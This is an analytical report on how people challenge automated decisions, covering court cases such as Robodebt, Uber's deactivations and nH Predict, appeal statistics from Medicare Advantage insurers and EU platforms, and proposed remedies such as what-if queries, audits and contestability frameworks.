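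Some people won, but their victories did not help anyone else. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt and that the department had to prove the debt itself. The department did not appeal or change its method. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other people could not cite them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the judge with nothing to decide.

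Deanna Amato won her case later that year with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The court declared that the department had lacked evidence that could support her debt. The government agreed to the declaration, and in practice it had to abandon the scheme. According to the 2021 judgment approving a class-action settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It refunded what it had collected and paid another A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

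An explanation of the individual debt did help here. People who understood the averaging and had kept their payslips could get their debts reduced. But this did not end the scheme, because the department could correct one debt and keep calculating the others the same way.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Suspected fraud or low customer ratings led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation, according to the European Data Protection Board's October summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. TechSpot reported that the fraud flags covered drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours or accept trips they did not mean to complete. The authority also found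 that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

The investigation began with a complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of 171 drivers. The deciding factor was the "complete absence of human intervention", as the French regulator CNIL put it in *Automated decisions* (2026), because EU law generally forbids such decisions without a person involved. The case therefore did not depend on whether any of the drivers had taken a detour.

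Uber has appealed, so the finding may not stand. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports the company's position that a person was always involved in permanent deactivations and that drivers could appeal. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority accepts that the practices have ended. But the fine does not compensate the drivers, and those who lost work have waited six years since the 2020 complaint for a decision that still does not clear them individually.

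A separate case in Amsterdam is better evidence that people need explanations. Two organisations representing drivers asked Uber for the reasons behind automated dismissals and the logic involved. A court ordered Uber to provide this information, and another judge made it pay €584,000 for not fully complying. According to *Uber fined €584,000 in robo-firing case for lack of transparency*, the missing information had obstructed the drivers' attempts to challenge their dismissals. The drivers could seek a review and had organisations to help them, but they did not know what they had to rebut.

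### Indian orders that cited missing judgments

In August 2026, the Indian customs service issued an order against the company Quanta Logistics that relied on two Supreme Court judgments. Quanta could not find the judgments in any database, and it asked the customs service for copies but received none. Its lawyer suggested to the Bombay High Court that an AI system had invented the judgments (Joshi, 2026, *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments*). Officials then agreed to withdraw the order, and the court quashed it on 30 October.

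Quanta did not need the department's files or a computer expert, because Supreme Court judgments are public. In Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026), Kerry Thornhill compares this with an imagined order that rests on an unexplained risk score. An importer could not look up the score, and could check it only if the department had kept the data and someone with authority reran the calculation. Thornhill also notes that the court made no finding of its own that the judgments were missing, and that the department did not admit to using AI.

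The Supreme Court had checked the citations itself in an earlier case, over a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees for passing off natural diamonds as laboratory-grown. Justice Datta's order in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (2026) records that some of the cited judgments did not exist, and others were real but did not support the point. A lower court had already upheld the penalty, which suggests that a checkable reason is of little use until someone checks it.

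Neither case settled whether the penalised party owed anything. Both went back for a fresh decision, the diamond case to a different officer, and the new decision could impose the same penalty by citing genuine precedents. The same difficulty arises with Huang and Grote's vegan patient, where discrediting the reason for a conclusion doesn't settle whether the conclusion is right.

A tax case that Bar and Bench reported came closer to the merits. The tax officer wrote that a supplier had not replied to an inquiry, and added 226.6 million rupees to a company's assessment. The company showed that the supplier had sent a detailed reply, and the tax authority's lawyer conceded that the officer seemed not to have considered it. The order also cited three judgments that did not exist. Whether or not software wrote any of this, the officer had stated a specific fact that the company could contradict,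 which it could not have done with an explanation such as "Your risk score was 0.46."

### A challenge that failed without an explanation

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting his COMPAS score. Loomis objected to the use of the score, but the developer kept the weights secret, so he could not show that the score was inaccurate or how much it depended on his sex. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court rejected his challenge, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

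A full explanation might have given Loomis a specific error to point to, but it might equally have made no difference, since the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The Houston teachers faced similar secrecy and did better, largely because their district had made low scores an official ground for dismissal. An operator that treats a score as one factor among several is harder to challenge, even when the score is just as secret.

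### What the successful challenges had in common

The table compares the seven main disputes.

| Dispute | Access to data or code | Outside help | Collective action | A reason people could check | What the operator could not justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Refused to teachers, limited for their expert | Lawyers and researchers | Union | No | Dismissals over scores that nobody could verify |
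| Arkansas | Some, during the lawsuit | Legal aid | Seven plaintiffs | No | A new method without proper public notice |
| Idaho | By court order | Lawyers and statisticians | Class action | No | A formula built on poor data |
| Michigan | Not needed to correct the findings | Lawyers | Class action | No | Accusations without evidence of fraud |
| Robodebt | Not needed | Legal aid | Test case, then class action | Yes, for those who knew about the averaging | Debts without evidence of fortnightly income |
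| Uber | Through the regulator | Human rights group | 171 drivers | No | Decisions without a person |
| Quanta | Not needed | Lawyers | None | Yes | Judgments it could not produce |

Access to the code was decisive only in Idaho. Expert help mattered there too, and in Houston the expert's most useful finding was that he could not reproduce the scores. Collective action was more common. It spread the cost and made it harder for the operator to end the matter by giving one person what they wanted, as the Australian department did with Masterton. Quanta managed alone, but it could hire senior counsel, unlike most people who object to automated decisions.

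The last column probably explains most of the successes. The challengers won once it was clear that the operator lacked something it was legally required to have. None of them had to prove that the decision about them was wrong, which is the overturn standard as Freiesleben and colleagues define it. Showing that the operator lacks required evidence is much easier for an outsider, because the operator has to produce it, but this depends on a law that requires the evidence. Five of the seven operators were public bodies that had to justify taking away a job, a benefit or money, and a sixth was the Indian customs service. A bank that refuses a loan has no comparable duty to prove that the applicant would default.

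Individual explanations helped most in the Indian cases, where the challenges were based on the stated reasons. They also helped some people with Robodebt debts. The lack of explanations hurt claimants in Idaho and Michigan. In Houston and Arkansas, a better explanation of one person's result would probably not have exposed the important faults.

Seven disputes cannot show how often any of these factors works. Most became famous because the failure was large, and all involved people who found a lawyer, a union or a campaigning group. People who gave up after the first letter left no judgment to study, and neither did people who read a clear explanation, spotted the mistake and had it corrected by telephone. Court cases could therefore easily make explanations look less useful than they are. Settlements and consent orders are also hard to interpret, because an operator may give in to avoid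 publicity or legal costs rather than because of the argument that seems to have won.

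## What appeal records show

Most people who object to a decision use the operator's own appeal process instead of going to court. Some operators must publish how often those appeals succeed. Two of the largest sets of records come from American health insurers and from online platforms in the EU.

### Denials by Medicare Advantage insurers

Medicare Advantage plans are privately run, government-funded alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health programme mainly for older people. The insurers that run them require prior authorisation for many expensive services, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors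 appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. That makes about 380,000 reversals, and about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The drop from 80.7% may not be real, because the newer figures cover only six insurers and leave out urgent requests. Insurers only had to publish percentages, which don't show what share of denials people appealed. An insurer that reports reversing 0% doesn't have to disclose whether it received any appeals.

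The figures also don't show how many of the denials were automated. The typical insurer answered within about a day. KFF thinks this partly reflects the growing use of AI and electronic systems, but an electronic form that reaches a human reviewer sooner would also save time. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

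### Why the success rate is not the error rate

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, people appeal 100 of the refusals, and reviewers reverse 80. The 80% reversal rate describes only the refusals that people appealed. If the reviewers are always right, 80 of those refusals were wrong, but any number of the other 900 could have been wrong too. The error rate for all 1,000 refusals could then be anywhere from 8% (80 wrong) to 98% (980 wrong).

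If people appeal a share *a* of refusals and reviewers reverse a share *r* of those, the error rate among refusals lies between *ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*). The gap is 1 − *a*, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate raises both bounds but does not narrow the range.

The table applies this to real records. The nursing-facility figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), and the others come from KFF. Traditional Medicare is the version the government runs itself.

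| Refusals | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Error rate if reviewers are always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented insurer | 10% | 80% | 8% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |

The true rate might be nearer the bottom of each range, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Data from traditional Medicare offer some support for this. Patients and suppliers appealed only 1.5% of refusals of certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, whereas they appealed 19.6% of refusals of ambulance transport and won 26.3%. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest success rate (51%). And the people with the strongest cases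 may be too ill to appeal.

Reviewers can also be wrong. If a doctor sends a missing document with the appeal, the first refusal may have been reasonable given what the insurer had. An insurer might also give in to almost anyone who appeals, which costs the insurer little when few people do. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Either nearly all the contested denials were wrong, or the second reviewers hardly ever defended the first decision.

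A low success rate is just as ambiguous. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in the privately managed part of Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this may make insurers take the first appeal more seriously. The lower rates elsewhere could therefore reflect less careful reviews of appeals rather than better initial decisions, though the patients and treatments also differ.

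### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay. Its tool nH Predict compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to deny care and knew that it had a "90% error rate".

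The complaint infers that rate from the share of denials that insurers or judges reversed on appeal. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% comes from research on Affordable Care Act plans, not Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both allegations.

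Even if most of the denials were wrong, the tool may not have made them. UnitedHealth Group argues in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only physicians can deny coverage and that they do not rely on nH Predict. It says other staff use the predictions to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review a stay, and that they stopped using them for prior authorisation in May 2023. However, patient advocates at the Medicare Rights Center cite reporting by the news outlet STAT that naviHealth uses AI to examine people's care needs.

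The inspector general's figures do not by themselves confirm the complaint. In June 2024, naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities and denied 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of the denials that people appealed. But if UnitedHealth is right, its staff had stopped using nH Predict for such requests a year earlier. Becker's also reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, where UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool at all, so a high denial rate is poor evidence that the tool was involved. Success on appeal also varies with the type of care. Across all the insurers, only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals were reversed, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

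A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, so either could have caused the increase.

*Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites that investigation and requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, rules or data. The judge did not rule on whether the tool made coverage decisions. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide, so the plaintiffs could win without showing how many denials were wrong. The court has not yet certified a class.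 In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 2027.

According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, a patient whose coverage of a nursing-facility stay is ending receives a standard notice, but gets the detailed explanation only after appealing. Patients therefore have to decide whether to appeal before they have seen the full reasons for the decision.

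### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users clear and specific reasons for removing their content or restricting their accounts. Users can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

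In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. These rates don't reliably show which platform makes the fewest mistakes, because the services handle different kinds of content and may define complaints differently.

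Neither set of totals separates automated decisions from human ones. Platforms should be able to separate the two, because the DSA requires them to tell each user whether they used automated means.

Users take very few disputes beyond a platform's internal complaint process. In the same six months, they submitted 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but many of those losses may have involved no review of the content, so independent reviewers may find platforms wrong less often than that rate suggests.

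Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that hears users' appeals against platforms, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Users won 88% of all decisions and 59% of those in which the centre could review the content.

Even the 59% mostly reflects complaints about other people's posts. Users who reported a post that the platform left up won 63% of reviewed cases. Those whose content the platform removed won 52%, and those with suspended accounts won 35%, though the centre had reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions. Users who win may also see no change, because the rulings are not binding and platforms do not consistently report whether they have complied.

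### Why so few people appeal

A low appeal rate may simply mean that people accept the decision. About a quarter of the Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 were only partial, and a patient who gets ten therapy sessions instead of fourteen may not think the other four are worth disputing. Explanations may also persuade people not to appeal, as they did in the Dublin experiment, whether or not the decision is right.

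Others may not know that they can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) said that platforms were keeping dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept secret", although the DSA requires them to inform users.

Cost and delay can make even a strong case not worth pursuing. The centre lets users submit disputes for free but takes 65 days on average to decide one. A patient whose nursing-facility coverage ends may have to leave or pay during an appeal. For traditional Medicare patients, the average payment for a nursing-facility stay was $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Some users may also fear a penalty for complaining. Platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, mostly at YouTube.

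Having help probably also affects how often patients appeal. Doctors can appeal on behalf of Medicare Advantage patients, and the share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may be less inclined to appeal its denials or may agree with them more often.

None of these records covers an operator that changed only its notices, which would be the best case for separating these readings from the effect of explanations. The DSA introduced the duty to give reasons and the right to complain together, so comparing records from before and after it can't separate their effects. The closest comparison is the opening of a new route for disputes about suspended accounts, which Appeals Centre Europe began accepting in June 2025. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 of them, making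 them its largest category. Platforms already had to give reasons for suspensions, so at least some of these users probably had a reason to object but nowhere to take their objection before the route opened.

American insurers may soon provide a better test of whether explanations affect appeals. A 2024 federal rule requires them to give doctors a specific reason for each denial from 2026. In Medicare Advantage and Medicaid, the deadline for answering non-urgent requests also fell from 14 days to 7 in 2026, so either the reasons or the shorter deadline could explain a change in appeals. Affordable Care Act plans kept the same deadline, so the effect of the reasons should be easier to isolate there. This will be possible only if insurers publish how many appeals they receive, which is still optional, though a proposed rule would make it compulsory.

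The table lists what operators could publish to help tell the readings apart.

| Possible reason for not appealing | Record to publish | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People accept correct decisions | Independent review of a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed | Few of them were wrong |
| People don't know they can appeal | The appeal rate for each version of the notice | Appeals rise when the notice makes the right more prominent |
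| Appealing costs too much | Appeals by amount at stake and by what people must pay meanwhile | People appeal less when waiting is more expensive |
| Appeals take too long | Waiting times and the number of abandoned appeals | More people give up as waits grow |
| People lack help | Who prepared each appeal, and who had access to an adviser | People with access to help appeal more often in similar cases |

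The first of these records would also narrow the range for the error rate. Suppose the invented insurer has independent reviewers check a random 100 of the 900 refusals that nobody appealed, and they find that 10 were wrong. That suggests about 90 errors among the 900. Adding the 80 reversals gives 170 wrong refusals in 1,000, or 17%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 12% and 24%, rather than anywhere from 8% to 98%. Michigan's figure of 93% for its automated fraud findings also came from staff reviewing the files, not from counting successful appeals.

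Operators would also have to record why they reversed each decision, since a reversal based on a new document is different from one based on the original file. They would need to record whether the software made the decision, recommended it or only scheduled the review. Without that, even an accurate error rate would not show how many mistakes came from the software.

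## Proposed remedies and how far they have been tested

With better statistics, an operator would know how many of its refusals are wrong, but somebody would still have to find each wrong refusal and reverse it. Researchers have proposed many ways to make that easier, though few seem to have been tested on real challenges to decisions.

Two refusals help to compare the proposals. The bank refused the woman whose debt-to-income ratio it had recorded as 47% instead of 37%. It also refused a self-employed man whose file was accurate. Its model was trained mostly on data from salaried people and puts his chance of repaying at 46%, although 55% of people with his features would repay.

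### Getting evidence to the applicant

The cheapest remedy is to show people their records before the decision. The woman's application form would list her debts, and she could see that one loan appeared twice. Some of the best evidence that people can find such errors comes from a US Federal Trade Commission study, published in 2013, in which researchers went through credit reports with 1,001 consumers. About a quarter found an error that might matter to a lender, about a fifth got a correction, and about one in twenty moved to a better risk category. People reading alone would probably find fewer errors. They also have little reason to report mistakes in their favour, and the bank needs proof of any correction, since some of those requested will be false. This remedy would not help the self-employed man, because his records are already correct.

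What-if queries would let applicants test the model as well as check their own record. Under the proposal in *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), people could request access within 30 days of a refusal and then submit up to 50 altered versions of their record. The operator would have to run these on the version of the model that made the decision and return the scores. A large enough change in the score would give grounds for an appeal, but would not by itself reverse the decision. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to justify the difference.

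The woman needs only one query, at 37%, which returns 0.52. The man could change "self-employed" to "salaried" and see his score rise, but the bank could reply that self-employed people repay less often.

Stewart expects standard checks for discrimination to take 10 to 15 queries. The limit of 50 is enough to try every combination of changes to five yes-or-no attributes, which takes 31 queries, but not to six, which takes 63. The limit is also meant to stop people from copying the model, but Stewart seems too confident that it would. A logistic regression with 40 inputs has 41 unknown numbers, so anyone who gets exact scores back can work out the formula from 41 well-chosen queries. A model with many interactions would take far more, but applicants could pool their results. The bank could return rounded scores, or just "approve" or "refuse", which would slow down copying but also hide from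 honest users how close they came to approval.

Queries can also expose private facts about the people whose records trained the model. Huang and Grote point out that the techniques for preventing this work only if the number of queries is limited, so each extra query helps an applicant search for errors but weakens other people's privacy. They also worry about gaming, because people who learn how a model works can adjust their answers to suit it, and better-off people are best able to do this. For fraud detection, where gaming matters most, Stewart would allow queries only through licensed representatives.

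Operators could also cheat by programming their systems to recognise test queries and treat them more fairly than real applications, much as some carmakers programmed engines to run cleanly during emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently from real applications.

The evidence for the plan is indirect. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. In the disputes that had ended, challengers who got some access to the system's data, outputs or logic succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those who got none. Challengers with access succeeded about as often after a detailed explanation from the operator (34 of 36) as after none (33 of 35).

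Stewart warns that stronger cases may simply be more likely to gain access. The coding adds to this problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so a good argument could count as access. One person coded all the cases, and two of the tables give different counts, 10 and 12, for challenges that failed without access. None of this tests what happens when ordinary applicants get 50 queries.

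The self-employed man might gain more from knowing how many equally good models would have approved him. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to choose the models for this count at random, without looking at his data, because it could otherwise pick a hundred that all refuse him. Each model would also have to meet the bank's fairness standards, which adds to the cost.

Disagreement between models may be too common to serve as a warning. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models to predict admission to a selective American university. The models were about equally accurate and differed only in which years of data they were trained on, but they placed 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Many of those differences would not change a decision, but a bank that reported every one would send reports to most applicants.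 The report could also mislead the man if all the models underrated him.

He might instead send the bank something the model never considered, such as signed contracts for two years of work, but he would have to persuade someone there that they matter. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Adding facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, improved researchers' predictions of those judges' decisions but worsened their predictions of the weaker judges' decisions. Extra facts therefore seem to help only if the person reading them knows how to use them, and a bank has to pay that person.

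### Advocates, reviewers and groups

Huang and Grote compare an applicant with a patient who has an unexplained headache. The patient knows her own habits but not which of them matters, and a good doctor asks the right questions. A case worker could similarly help an applicant use a limited number of queries, either by testing the most likely suspicion first or by spreading the queries over different possibilities. This is probably the most expensive remedy because each case needs a trained person.

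Two randomised trials in Massachusetts, neither about automated decisions, suggest that the value of an advocate depends on the procedure. James Greiner and colleagues found that about two-thirds of tenants facing eviction kept their homes when offered full legal representation, compared with about one-third of those offered more limited help. But in appeals over unemployment benefits, they found that an offer of representation from law students had no detectable effect on who won and delayed the outcome. Judges in the benefit hearings may already have asked many of the questions an advocate would have asked.

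Human review is the remedy that laws most often require, but experiments on it have produced conflicting results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that was either discriminatory or designed to be fair. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

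Lee and colleagues found much less deference. In their experiment on 19,545 real applications, admissions officers saw a score from one of the two models, chosen at random. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true effect could still be as large as 1.1 points, a substantial increase when only about 4% of these applicants got in. The experiment also can't show whether the officers corrected mistakes, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

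The evidence from child protection is more encouraging. According to studies that Lee and colleagues summarise, hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the system displayed the wrong one, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In one American county, the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 20% under the algorithm alone, and workers' judgement reduced it to 9%. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, also estimated that human oversight reduced disparities in investigations compared with always following the algorithm.

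However, one study that Lee and colleagues cite found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Another found that judges in Kentucky set harsher bail terms than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

Part of the difference may come from what reviewers can see. A hotline worker hears details that the score leaves out, while a recruiter looking at one recommendation cannot tell that the system favours men overall. Time also matters. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly, and other work in which they relied on them too much when their own knowledge was most valuable.

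Nearly all these experiments study people who see a recommendation before a decision, not reviewers who handle a complaint afterwards. A complaint gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the system, and the woman's payslips would be hard to ignore. But the reviewer usually works for the operator and may not want to call a colleague's decision wrong. The man is in a weaker position because his file contains no error and the score looks like any other.

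*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to discourage rubber-stamping. Reviewers would form their own view before seeing the system's, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Managers would check a sample of the agreements and make sure that overriding the system did not harm anyone's career. Training would include cases in which the system was known to be wrong. An operator could also add similar cases to its reviewers' ordinary work without telling them, and count how many of the errors they caught. This would measure its review process better than any of the published experiments.

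Some errors become visible only when people complain together. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) suggests publicising appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes, along with regular reviews of recurring problems.

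Suppose many self-employed applicants complain. The bank can't know whether those it refused would have repaid, but it has records of those it narrowly approved. If the model gave 200 self-employed borrowers an average repayment probability of 0.52 and 61% of them repaid, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Applicants could show this only as a group, and only if they got the bank's records.

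Placing the burden of proof on the operator would make those records easier to get. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes an appeal as a formal argument that the operator has to begin. If the bank says only that it should refuse the loan, the woman can deny this without evidence, and the bank must then give a reason. When it cites a ratio of 47%, she can dispute that too, and if the bank has no good answer, she wins. The scheme is purely conceptual. It also needs a way of ranking arguments, and the parties may disagree about that as much as about the loan.

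This approach has limits in lending, because no bank can prove that a particular applicant would default. A strict burden of proof would force banks to lend to almost anyone who complained. A bank could reasonably be required to prove that the recorded facts are true and that its model is accurate for people like the applicant. Stewart adds a useful rule that operators who fail to keep the relevant evidence should face a presumption against them.

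### Models, records and audits that outsiders can check

A model simple enough to read would let the woman redo the calculation once she knew what figure the bank had used. Whether such models are less accurate than complex ones depends on the data and on the readable model chosen. In 2015, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data. Several complex methods predicted significantly better than logistic regression, the lending industry's standard.

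But some readable models predict better than logistic regression. In the same year, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to predicting deaths from pneumonia. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, so doctors can inspect every part of it as a graph. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 85.8% of the time. The figure was 84.6% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read, and 84.3% for logistic regression.

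A small loss of accuracy might be worth accepting if a readable model lets more people get wrongful refusals corrected. Suppose a complex model gets 15% of 100,000 decisions wrong and a readable one gets 16% wrong, which is 1,000 more mistakes. If half of the readable model's 16,000 mistakes are wrongful refusals, correcting one in eight of those 8,000 would make up the difference. This assumes that those refusals could not have been corrected under the complex model, and that reviewers do not also reverse correct refusals.

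People can still miss a readable model's mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A reviewer at the bank could have the same trouble with a page of points and weights.

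Decision records help with any kind of model. The operator keeps the inputs, the model version and the threshold, so a reviewer can rerun the case months later. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes adding a list of rules in a form that software can check. Its example is Lufthansa, whose fares rose by up to 30% after a rival airline went bankrupt. The company first replied to complaints by saying its pricing algorithm had acted autonomously, but the German competition authority did not consider that relevant. The authority cleared Lufthansa after it showed that only its more expensive fare classes were available because the cheaper ones were booked, and that prices within each class were in line with earlier years. To show this, Lufthansa needed records of sales and prices rather than an account of the algorithm.

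A bank could similarly write a rule that no loan may appear twice in a file and check every contested decision against it. This check would catch the error in the woman's record even if she never noticed it. Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge that thorough records may conflict with privacy, that complex laws are hard to turn into checkable rules, and that the approach still needs real-world trials.

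Independent audits are better suited to the self-employed man's problem. An auditor could compare the model's estimates with repayments separately for salaried and self-employed borrowers, both before the bank used the model and every year afterwards. But auditors find only the problems they look for, and individuals can do little with the findings. As Stewart notes, an applicant can't contest her own rejection with a finding that the system disadvantages her group by 3%.

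Audits also depend on enforcement. Since 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools, and employers must publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. The law leaves employers considerable discretion over whether their tools are covered, so a missing report does not prove a violation. Voluntary certificates may be weaker still. Alfrink and colleagues report that these certificates are difficult to enforce and that there is little evidence they increase trust.

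The remaining option is not to automate a decision that nobody can properly review. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) says that government designers should always consider this option and build in an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a system that proves too hard to contest. Amsterdam did something similar with Smart Check, a readable model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city tested it on real applications in 2023, found new biases and no clear improvement over its existing process, and abandoned it, as MIT Technology Review and its partners reported in 2025. The drawback is that people make the decisions instead, and they can be no easier to challenge than software, as with the Indian land officials who lost applications and asked for bribes.

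### Three design frameworks

Several groups have combined these remedies into general guidance. Alfrink and colleagues reviewed research from 2016 to 2021 and extracted five features that a contestable system should have:

- built-in safeguards, such as a second system that flags disagreements for human review
- controls that let people correct or override a decision
- explanations, including why the operator considers the decision a good one
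- a way to request human review
- tools for outsiders to examine the system as a whole

Alfrink and colleagues add six practices for developers: anticipating harm before building anything, involving affected people in disputes over the design, checking quality during development, monitoring it after launch, training users, and accepting oversight by third parties. The framework's main strength is that it covers the period before anyone receives a refusal. It offers much less guidance on which items matter most if an operator can adopt only three. Alfrink and colleagues call it preliminary and in need of testing. They later used it to design an imaginary system of camera cars, which they discussed with Amsterdam civil servants, but no one used it to contest a real decision.

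Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose measuring contestability with a questionnaire on eight properties: explainability, openness to challenges, traceability, safeguards against retaliation, adaptation after challenges, audits, ease of use and the quality of explanations. For example, a system scores 0 for having no audit, 1 for an internal audit and 2 for an independent external audit. The answers combine into an overall score between 0 and 1.

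The method makes it easier to see what a system lacks, and Moreira and colleagues apply it to case studies in several fields. But the operator fills in the questionnaire, and none of the eight properties measures the share of wrong decisions that get reversed. A bank could score well by translating its forms, publishing deadlines and hiring an outside auditor, even if its reviewers rejected every valid complaint.

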